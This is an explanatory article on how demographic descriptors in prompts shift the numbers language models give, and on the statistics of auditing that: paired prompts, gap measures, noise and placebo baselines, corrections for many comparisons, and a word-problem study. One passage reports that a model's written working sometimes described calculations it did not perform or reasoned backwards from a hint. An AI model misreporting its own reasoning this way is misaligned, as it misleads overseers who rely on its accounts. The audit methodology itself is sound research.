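# How demographic descriptors in prompts change the numbers language models give

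## What is being tested: one prompt, two groups, two numbers

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and continues it. People also ask these programs for numbers, such as the answer to a homework problem, a salary to ask for, a grade for an essay, an interest rate, or the risk of a disease. Many such prompts mention somebody's race, gender, religion, caste or disability, and researchers want to know whether this changes the number. A demographic descriptor is a word or phrase that states a person's group outright, such as "a woman" or "I am a Black man". A cue is anything in a prompt that signals a group, including a name or a dialect.

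The basic test uses a counterfactual pair, meaning two prompts that differ only in the demographic cue. For example, one prompt might read, "A Christian shopkeeper sells 36 apples on Monday and 59 on Tuesday. How many apples is that in all?" The other replaces "Christian" with "Muslim". The answer to both is 95. If a model answers 95 to one and 85 to the other, it has made a mistake that we can identify without a theory of fairness. A single mistake proves little, because models sometimes make arithmetic errors anyway. But if the model gave more wrong answers for Muslim shopkeepers than for Christian ones over thousands of problems, that would be evidence that the cue affects its accuracy.

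Another pair of prompts is about pay. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models a request from someone with a job offer as a software engineer at a large Seattle company. The person has a computer science degree and three years of freelance work, and wants to know what starting salary to ask for, as a single dollar figure. In one version, a line before the request, written like a chatbot's stored memory, records that the user is a Black male. The other version changes "Black" to "White". Suppose a model answered $135,000 to the first and $140,000 to the second (invented figures). A recruiter could defend either answer, but the difference is a problem because the prompt already gives the job, the place, the education and the experience. Tonneau and colleagues wrote their salary prompts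 to contain every factor that should legitimately affect pay, so that they could treat a gap between groups as bias.

The apple problem is a fixed-answer task, which has one correct answer that an auditor can check each reply against. The salary request is an open estimate, which has no correct value. The auditor can only compare the two replies in the pair with each other, and the comparison is meaningful only if there is a reason to think the group should not matter. An audit is a planned set of such pairs, run on a model to look for differences between groups.

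### How a language model produces a number

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The number 140000 is therefore six tokens under the first scheme and two under the second.

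The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next piece of text. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that token is

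$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low $T$ piles the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the software simply takes that token every time.

Suppose that, for the first salary prompt, a model gives the token "140" a probability of 40% and "135" a probability of 36%, and that swapping one word in the prompt changes these to 37% and 39%. At temperature 0, the user sees the answer drop by $5,000. If "140" had started at 60%, a much larger shift in the probabilities could have left the answer unchanged. So whether a demographic effect on the probabilities shows up in the answer depends on how far apart the leading candidates were to begin with, as well as on the size of the effect.

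How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with three-digit tokens has to finish a sum such as 36 + 59 in one pass, because the whole answer is a single token. A model that writes digit by digit needs only the next digit and can leave the rest for later passes. For a salary, the first digit largely determines the amount, so a choice between "9" and "1" is a choice between a salary in the $90,000s and one over $100,000.

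Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

Models can also write out their working before the final answer. This working is called the chain of thought, and it helps a great deal with hard arithmetic. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading models of the time on numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Nearly all of them compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and they added very well with or without long working. They multiplied and divided badly unless they wrote at length, typically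 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Adding apples in the dozens is well within these models' abilities, so a wrong total more likely reflects how the model handled the wording than a failure to add.

The chain of thought is less useful as evidence of why a model gave a particular number. Anthropic's researchers found that the written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched the internal computation. For the cosine of a large number, the written steps sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of, and when the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from it. So if the chain of thought for a salary recommendation does not mention race, an auditor cannot conclude that race played no part.

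Auditors used to set the temperature to 0 to try to get one stable number per prompt. This never quite worked, because commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at that setting, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes. Some of the strongest current models no longer offer the option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that thinking is always on for those models and tells callers to leave temperature out. Auditors of these models therefore have to send each prompt many times and compare two distributions of numbers.

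### Where the group enters the prompt

The descriptor applies to the shopkeeper, a character in the problem, and not to the unnamed user the model is answering. In prompts with loan applications, essays to grade or patient records, the descriptor also applies to a third person, who suffers the consequences if the number shifts.

In the salary pair, the user is the member of the group. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) likewise opened each request for career advice with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" and kept the rest the same. They measured tone rather than numbers, and found that GPT-4 hedged more when responding to younger men. Users seldom introduce themselves like that, so Tonneau and colleagues also signalled the user's group through a first name, African American English, or an earlier conversation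 written by a member of the group.

An instruction can also give the identity to the model itself, as in "You are an Asian American assistant". Much of the work on these persona prompts has a different purpose from bias audits. Tonneau and colleagues distinguish such audits from role-playing and simulation, in which researchers ask a model to answer as a member of some group would. In that work, a change in the output may be intended. For example, someone who has a model fill in an opinion survey as a retired farmer wants the persona to change the answers. But the sum of 36 and 59 should be the same under any persona, and if a persona makes the model worse at sums, everyone who uses the assistant is worse off, whatever group they belong to.

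### When the number should change

Some numbers depend on the group. Women live longer than men on average, so a model should give a higher life expectancy for a 40-year-old woman than for a 40-year-old man. It would be wrong to give the same figure for both, even though that would look even-handed.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research had mostly stopped considering such cases. They found that a model could pass 32 of 37 earlier language model benchmarks (standard test sets) by ignoring group differences. One of their counterexamples is the United States military draft, which applies only to men. They separate descriptive questions, which ask about facts, from normative questions, which ask what ought to happen, and they set aside questions that don't make clear which kind they are.

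Questions about pay can be descriptive or normative. "What do female software engineers in Seattle earn on average?" is descriptive, and if there is a gap in the pay data, an accurate answer will reflect it. "What should I ask for?", from a woman who has stated her qualifications, is normative, and the gap in the data is no reason to quote her a lower figure. A vague prompt about a woman's salary could be either, so a difference in the replies is hard to interpret. Medicine has some of the most disputed cases, such as equations for kidney function that adjusted the result for race.

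To measure both kinds of mistake, Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One score is the share of the first half that a model gets right. The other is the share of the model's distinctions that were warranted, so a model can't do well by drawing them everywhere.

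Newer models still have difficulty with this. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative sets on ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They tried a two-step prompt that had the model decide whether group membership should matter before answering. On the questions that call for a distinction, this prompt scored best in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They attribute this to a tendency to fall back on equal treatment, the easier rule, when a model faces both decisions at once. The normative questions rest on contested values (one set asks which groups deserve an effort to raise their numbers in an occupation), and none asks for a quantity, so the result applies to salaries and risks only by analogy. Even so, it is a reason not to treat a gap of zero as a pass.

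### Counterfactual fairness

Work on prompt pairs usually takes its definition of fairness from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. In plain words, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. As a formula, for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a) = \Pr(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a)$$

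Here $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, and both sides describe the same person, whose actual group is $a$ and whose other recorded attributes are $x$. The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ shows the value the group is set to. The person's unobserved background stays fixed, and anything that depends on the group changes too.

The definition covers more than a one-word swap, because changing race also changes whatever race affects. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one race also tend to like red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. We can write the taste for red as $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and the accident risk as $Y = \gamma U$, where $U$ is aggressiveness and $A$ is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. An insurer who looks only at the car never uses race, yet overcharges the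 group. Changing the race in the file but not the car leaves the price the same, so a counterfactual pair would detect nothing. An insurer who knows both the car and the driver's race can recover the aggressiveness, $U = (X - \alpha A)/\beta$, and charge for that alone. This is fair by the definition, but the same swap now changes the predicted risk by $\alpha\gamma/\beta$, and a naive audit would report discrimination.

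A counterfactual pair measures the direct effect of the words while the rest of the record stays the same. Whether that is the right comparison depends on the case. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that anyone applying the definition must first choose which other worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to ours. The salary pair compares a Black man and a White man with the same degree and the same three years of freelancing, and leaves out any obstacles one of them faced in getting that far. For salary advice, keeping the record the same seems reasonable, because the employer will pay for the qualifications.

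### From résumés to prompts

The method is older than language models. In a correspondence test, researchers send employers written applications from invented people and vary the details that signal race. British studies did this from 1970. A related design sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and they know what the study is for.

The best-known correspondence test is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They took distinctively White and distinctively African American first names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not reliably associate with the intended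 race. Most advertisements received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly chose which résumé carried an African American name.

Résumés with White names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with African American names 6.45%. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate for White names from 8.5% to nearly 11%, but for African American names only from 6.2% to 6.7%. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly because 83% called nobody. The discrimination was visible only when the results were added up across advertisements, and for the same reason, a single pair of salaries from a model is little evidence of how it treats two groups.

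Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that a callback is a crude outcome, well short of a job or a wage, and that some employers may not have noticed the names or inferred race from them. Model audits improve on both points because they can record a dollar figure and state the group outright. They can also send the same text twice with only one word changed, whereas two nearly identical résumés would have looked strange to the employers in the study.

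Stating the group in a prompt may convey more than the group itself, though. Bertrand and Mullainathan had considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but chose names because they felt that such an affiliation might convey more than race. Few people mention their race when they ask what salary to request, so a model's answer may change simply because the prompt mentions it.

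## How a shift in the numbers is measured

An audit begins with base prompts, which are requests that are complete except for a gap where the cue goes. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), which tested pay advice in India, built each prompt from a phrase naming the user's group, a fixed description of the user's record, and one of two or three wordings of the question. Each group gets every record and every wording. Otherwise, one group might get weaker records, and the gap in salaries would reflect that.

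Descriptors need to be chosen carefully because they can differ in length and grammar as well as in meaning. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave every patient in their clinical prompts a one-line descriptor with the same grammar and number of words. In an earlier version of their design, the prompts about patients with limited English also had a different form, so either the limited English or the form could have changed the reply.

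The auditor then sends each prompt many times and saves every reply in full. If the auditor runs the model, both prompts in a pair can use the same seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, where models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10. Matching the seeds removes some of the random variation between the two replies, but not all of it, because they can still diverge after a few words.

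Next, a program has to find the number in each reply, which requires rules for forms such as "$135,000", "135k" and "between $130,000 and $140,000". The auditor should fix these rules before looking at any gaps, to avoid choosing the ones that give the more interesting result. No set of rules will handle every reply. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) audited models that were supposed to answer with the letter of an option, but four of them sometimes wrote out the option's text instead. A second pass matched most of those replies to a letter, but 0.1% to 3.2% remained unreadable. The auditor should also record retries. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave local models one more try at a malformed reply, at a temperature of 0.2 instead of the default, and did not log how often this happened in their main runs, so an unknown share of their data comes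 from a different setting.

Some replies contain no number because the model declined to give one. Dropping them is safe only if the refusals are unrelated to the numbers the model would have given. Suppose a model gives salary figures to disabled engineers but declines to give them to disabled cleaners. Dropping the refusals raises the average salary for disabled users, so the audit shows a gap in their favour.

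In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) found the same kind of error in a different task. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names, then used its labels to compare the ages of White and Black voters. The true gap was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years, partly because the model left older Black voters unlabelled especially often. Filling in the missing labels with a tool that classifies everyone removed that part of the error.

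If a paired audit drops both replies whenever one is missing, it compares the groups on the same prompts, but the result covers only the prompts that the model answered for both groups. A difference in refusals is also a difference in treatment, so the results should include each group's refusal rate. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a commercial model, Jev, that abstained on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias test. Its bias score was close to zero largely because the score counts only the questions on which a model does not abstain.

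### Gaps with and without a sign

What remains is a list of paired numbers. The auditor subtracts within each pair before averaging, and whatever the two prompts share (the job, the city, the wording) drops out. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the numbers for groups A and B on base prompt $i$, and there are $n$ pairs, then

$$\text{mean signed gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|a_i-b_i|$$

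Nair and colleagues use a relative version of the absolute gap, which lets them combine salaries in rupees with raises in percent:

$$\Delta_i\% = \frac{|a_i-b_i|}{(a_i+b_i)/2}\times 100$$

Dividing by the midpoint of the pair means that it makes no difference which group comes first. Here are all three measures for five invented pairs of salaries, in thousands of dollars:

| Group A | Group B | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
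|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104 | −4 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 100 | 96 | +4 | 4 | 4.1% |
| 100 | 105 | −5 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 95 | +5 | 5 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| **Mean** | | **0** | **3.6** | **3.6%** |

The mean absolute gap is $3,600 and the mean signed gap is zero. It would be accurate to report that salaries "differ by 3.6% between groups," but the two groups' average salaries are equal. Suppose instead that group B had received 96, 96, 97, 96 and 97 thousand dollars, against 100 thousand each time. The mean absolute gap would still be $3,600, but group B would have received less on every prompt. The mean absolute gap therefore doesn't show whether the differences consistently favor one group.

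A signed average can hide gaps because opposite effects cancel. A model might quote higher salaries for women in nursing jobs and for men in engineering jobs, and the average gap could still be zero. The auditor has to run the first pair many more times to find out whether its $4,000 gap is due to that prompt or to chance.

Audits often also report the share of pairs whose relative gap exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

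$$\text{share above } \tau = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \Delta_i\% > \tau}{n}\times 100$$

In the table, 60% of pairs differ by more than 4%, 20% by more than 5%, and none by more than 10%, the threshold Nair and colleagues chose. This measure picks up occasional large gaps that an average would dilute. But it ignores the direction of the gap, and the result depends heavily on the threshold the auditor chooses. With a 4% threshold, the second pair counts and the first doesn't, although both differ by $4,000.

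For a fixed-answer task, the auditor can score each reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, which makes the mean signed gap a difference in accuracy. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs of word problems, a model gets 30 right only in the Christian version and 10 right only in the Muslim version. The gap is 2 percentage points. In the other 960 pairs, the model gets both versions right or both wrong, so they don't show which version it does better on. McNemar's test calculates how likely the split in the remaining 40 pairs would be if religion made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favor either version. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would happen about twice in a thousand tries.

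### Standardised gaps and stable rankings

Cohen's $d$ expresses a gap in standard deviations, so that auditors can compare a salary with a rating from 1 to 5:

$$d = \frac{\bar a-\bar b}{s}, \qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2+s_b^2}{2}}$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the standard deviations of the numbers for each group, assuming both groups have equally many numbers. The size of $d$ depends on which jobs the audit covers. If it covers a single job, and a model's answers have a standard deviation of $4,000, a gap of $2,000 gives $d = 0.5$. If it covers jobs from cleaner to surgeon, with a standard deviation of $20,000, the same gap gives $d = 0.1$, though each user loses just as much money. A $d$ is therefore hard to interpret without the gap in dollars.

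With more than two groups, an auditor may want to know whether the same ones keep coming out on top. Kendall's $W$ measures this. For each of $m$ prompts, rank the $k$ groups by the number they received, and let $R_j$ be the sum of the ranks of group $j$. With no ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{k}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

If four prompts all put three groups in the same order, the rank sums are 4, 8 and 12, and $W$ is $12\times 32/(16\times 24) = 1$. If the orders are random, $W$ averages $1/m$ for $m$ prompts, which is 0.25 for four prompts and 0.02 for fifty, so a value of $W$ is hard to interpret without the number of prompts. The Friedman test checks whether $W$ is higher than random orders would produce. Nair and colleagues report $W$ beside the relative gap because a model can produce large gaps that favour different groups on different prompts, or smaller gaps that consistently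 favour the same groups.

### How far the numbers move on their own

A model can give different salaries for the same prompt, so most pairs will show some gap even if the cue has no effect. The auditor measures this noise level by rerunning one unchanged prompt and finding the typical difference between any two replies. Ten replies give 45 such comparisons.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much answers vary between identical runs, using 16 invented patients and a Claude Haiku 4.5 endpoint making yes-or-no clinical decisions. Two runs on the same patient gave different answers 8.7% of the time. This rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a question for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so an auditor can't reuse the noise level from another study.

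Subtracting the noise works for squared gaps. If $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of repeated answers to the two prompts, and $\delta$ is the real difference between their averages, then with independent runs

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-b)^2\right] = \sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\delta^2$$

The mean squared gap in the five-pair example is 16.4. If repeated answers to an unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of about $2,900, noise alone would produce a value that large, and the demographic descriptors need not have had any effect.

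Subtracting mean absolute gaps without squaring the gaps first gives the wrong shift. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $4,000. With no group effect, the mean absolute gap is about $4,510. A real shift of $2,000 on every prompt raises it only to about $4,790, so the subtraction gives $280. If the gaps are measured in thousands of dollars and squared before averaging, the mean is 36 with the shift and 32 without it. The difference is 4, and its square root recovers the $2,000. The mean signed gap needs no subtraction, because noise pushes it up as often as down. Over 100 pairs, its standard error (the typical size of its error) would be about $570, small enough to detect the shift.

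For yes-or-no decisions, Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the same relation for the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes. The expected flip rate is the average of the two prompts' noise levels plus $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is now the change in the probability of a yes. If a descriptor lowers a patient's chance of getting an opioid by 10 percentage points, it adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. A flip rate no higher than the noise is therefore poor evidence of fairness. A signed comparison of how often each group got the drug would be much more likely to detect the effect.

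Averaging five replies per prompt cuts the variance of the noise to a fifth. Majority voting also reduces noise in decisions, but less efficiently. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, voting over five runs removed only 39% of the noise, because a decision that is close to 50–50 stays unstable however many votes are taken.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

In principle, a model at temperature 0 gives the same reply to the same prompt every time. Thinking Machines sent an open Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave "Queens, New York" as the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace, and eight gave "New York City".

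The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A busy service processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds, so the scores for one user's tokens can depend on traffic. Thinking Machines rewrote the software to keep the order fixed and got 1,000 identical replies, but in a speed test the work took 42 seconds instead of 26.

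At temperature 0, rounding changes the reply only where two tokens are nearly tied, but long chains of thought contain many near ties. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, and one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across them. They recommend sampling several times at a higher temperature and reporting error bars. Rounding also affects sampled replies. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, where the leading candidates for a salary often fall.

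Setting the temperature to 0 reduces noise. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, three of four models run locally then gave the same answers on every rerun, while a model on a commercial service still gave different answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. But even a model that gives the same answer on every rerun can change its answer when the wording changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that grade call-centre staff. Claude 3.5 Haiku never changed its verdict on a rerun, but changed 10.57% of verdicts when the demographic details changed. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 1.33% of verdicts on reruns and 5.41% with changed details, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 9.00% and 10.88%. The paper treats the excess over reruns as a sign of unfairness, but reruns can't establish that because they don't show how many verdicts an equally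 small edit with no demographic meaning would have changed.

### Placebo changes

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning changed it 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without this baseline, an auditor would have reported that gender affects about one diagnosis in seven.

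The placebo has to change about as much of the prompt as the demographic edit does. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of answers that flipped on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%, so a heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of a one-word swap. They also checked whether rerunning the prompt would have been a sufficient baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit moved the answers more than a rerun did, but in 12 of those 14 it moved them no more than the paraphrase did. The two baselines can differ widely. One small Qwen model tested by Mozo Quesada and colleagues changed at most 4.2% of its choices on a rerun, but 38% to 73%, depending on the category, when two answer options swapped places.

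Paraphrases are imperfect placebos. If a reworded sentence slightly changes the medical details, the baseline comes out too high and the test misses real effects. A paraphrase also doesn't mention identity, so it can't show whether a model reacts to the group or to the oddness of users describing themselves. An irrelevant personal detail, such as "I am a left-handed person", is a better placebo for that purpose.

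Counting changed answers can also miss a small shift in one direction. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B choose the profession for biographies of professors and nurses, then swapped the gender. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But a regression that took the direction of the change into account showed that making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that a shift of this size seldom changed its answer.

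### Prompts, names and runs are different kinds of evidence

Suppose an auditor signals race with five names per group and runs each name 1,000 times. That makes 5,000 numbers per group, but only five names. If the model happens to give one of them high salaries for reasons that have nothing to do with race, more runs won't reveal it. A regression with random effects handles this by giving each prompt and each name a term of its own:

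$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \beta G_j + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the answer to prompt $i$ with name $j$ on run $k$, and $G_j$ is 1 for names from group A and 0 for names from group B. The gap between the groups is $\beta$. The random effects $u_i$ and $v_j$ capture how far each prompt and each name is from the average, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the noise of a single run.

With a run-to-run standard deviation of $4,000, treating all 5,000 numbers as independent gives $\beta$ a standard error of $80. If names within a group differ with a standard deviation of $1,000, the true standard error is about $640, almost all of it because there are only five names. A $300 gap is more than three times the first standard error but less than half the second. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used five names for each combination of race and gender and fitted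 a model of this kind. Young and Matthews used two per group, which can expose one odd name but gives a poor estimate of how much names vary.

The auditor can also account for the choice of prompts with a bootstrap interval. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the gap, and do this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. For the five salary pairs, it runs from −$3,600 to +$3,600, so their mean signed gap of zero is compatible with a substantial advantage for either group.

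Resampling should draw whole prompts, each with all its replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues first measured noise at 13.6% on four patients, then at 8.7% on sixteen. More runs on the original four would not have corrected the first figure. Nair and colleagues resampled pairs of groups instead. Their 24 caste labels form 276 pairs for each prompt, but those pairs come from only 24 replies, so the resulting intervals are too narrow.

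### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests 100 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect about five statistically significant gaps even if the model treats everyone identically. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies, enough to produce about 69 such gaps by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Holm's method does nearly the same but relaxes the threshold a little after each success. Both limit the chance of even one false alarm, and with a thousand comparisons they miss a lot of real gaps. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the auditor reports. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

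$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and accepts that one and all the smaller ones, where $q$ is the tolerated share. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.4 and $q = 0.05$, it accepts three, whereas Bonferroni and Holm accept only the first. None of Young and Matthews' 1,386 comparisons survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that finds no gap may have been unable to detect one. One check is to plant a gap of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a gap of 0.50 in their triage rankings, they recovered 0.48. They measured a planted gap of 0.10 as 0.08, with an interval that included zero, so their method could not reliably detect gaps that small. Yang and colleagues checked their procedure by swapping a patient's gender and asking the model whether the patient was male. The smaller of their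 two models changed its answer in 87% of cases, far above the paraphrase baseline.

An auditor can also work out in advance how small a gap the design can detect. A gap has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level. With a run-to-run standard deviation of $4,000 and one reply per prompt, detecting a $1,000 gap takes about 250 pairs of prompts, or more if the gap varies from pair to pair.

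An ordinary test assumes there is no gap, and a small or noisy audit will often fail to reject that assumption. An equivalence test instead requires the auditor to show that any gap is too small to matter. The auditor first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, and the whole 90% interval for the gap must then lie within that margin on either side of zero. The five salary pairs would fail such a test with a margin of $1,000, even though their average gap is exactly zero.

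Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within one point on the 10-point scale, which is good evidence that the models rated the groups alike to that precision. In their first study, they found no significant difference in the decision to prescribe strong opioids, but they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

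## Word problems that mention a group

In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested whether a demographic descriptor changes a model's answer to a simple comparison. Each of the 300 problems in their test set, MathComp, describes two people who spend time or money, travel some distance or do something else countable. The model has to answer in one word whether the second person's total is "more" than, "less" than or "equal" to the first's.

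The prompt used to generate the problems includes an example that goes roughly like this. Person A cleans for 8 hours on Mondays, half as long on Wednesdays, and twice as long on Saturdays. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Mondays, but twice as long on Wednesdays and half as long on Saturdays. Both clean for 28 hours in total (8 + 4 + 16 and 8 + 16 + 4), so the right answer is "equal". In the demographic version, "Person A" becomes "a person", and "Person B" becomes "a woman", "a Black person" or one of five other descriptors.

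Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the problems, with an equation for each person's total. Two reviewers checked the equations, and a script calculated the correct answers, which were "more" for 87 problems, "less" for 119 and "equal" for 94. In May 2025, Shafiei and colleagues ran the problems at temperature 0 on six models that are now old: Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models.

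Every problem comes in 14 versions, which differ in the wording and position of one extra sentence. The sentence has seven wordings, one of which is neutral and makes no comparison. The other six use "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question, such as whether Person A spent more, or in a passing remark, such as that Person A often spends more. Each wording can go at the beginning or the end of the prompt. The extra sentence never changes the arithmetic.

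### Which way the errors go

To see whether a wording or a descriptor pushes answers in one direction, Shafiei and colleagues calculate a directional error rate for each of the three possible answers $y$:

$$\text{DirErr}(y) = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y \text{ and } y_i \neq y\}|}{|\{i : y_i \neq y\}|}$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to problem $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer. The denominator counts the problems where $y$ is wrong, and the numerator counts how many of those the model answered with $y$. "More" is wrong for 213 of the 300 problems, including the cleaning problem. A model that always answered "more" would have a rate of 100% for "more" and 0% for the other two answers, and would still get 29% of the problems right.

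The wording had a large effect even when the problem mentioned no group. Across the 14 wordings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 1% to 58%. Adding a remark containing "equal" to the start of the prompt raised its rate of wrong "equal" answers from 43% to 95%.

A remark containing "less" made Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer "more". Shafiei and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions about demographic groups may override the wording, but this also happened in the problems without descriptors. A simpler explanation may be that the remark is about Person A and the answer is about Person B. If Person A often spends less, then Person B presumably spends more. Consistent with this, a remark containing "more" at the end of the prompt raised the model's wrong "less" answers from 12% to 46%. GPT-4o mini seems to have repeated the word instead, since the same remark raised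 its wrong "more" answers from 69% to 96%.

### What the descriptors changed

Shafiei and colleagues conclude that descriptors amplify the drift. The table shows the percentage of wrong "more" answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for five of the 14 wordings, and the average over all 14.

| Wording | No descriptor | African | Asian | Hispanic | White | Black | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
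| "Less", question at end | 31 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 50 | 36 | 41 |
| "Less", remark at beginning | 51 | 74 | 76 | 77 | 74 | 75 | 59 | 60 |
| "More", remark at end | 25 | 24 | 31 | 29 | 12 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| Neutral, at end | 46 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 38 | 38 | 32 | 38 |
| Neutral, at beginning | 26 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 | 33 | 36 |
| **Average of 14 wordings** | **25** | **36** | **35** | **36** | **33** | **32** | **34** | **36** |

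Adding a descriptor usually made this model more likely to answer "more" wrongly, raising the rate in 77 of the 98 combinations of 14 wordings and seven descriptors. The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt ended with a direct question about "less", the rate rose from 31% to between 36% and 58%. When it ended with neutral wording, the rate fell for every group.

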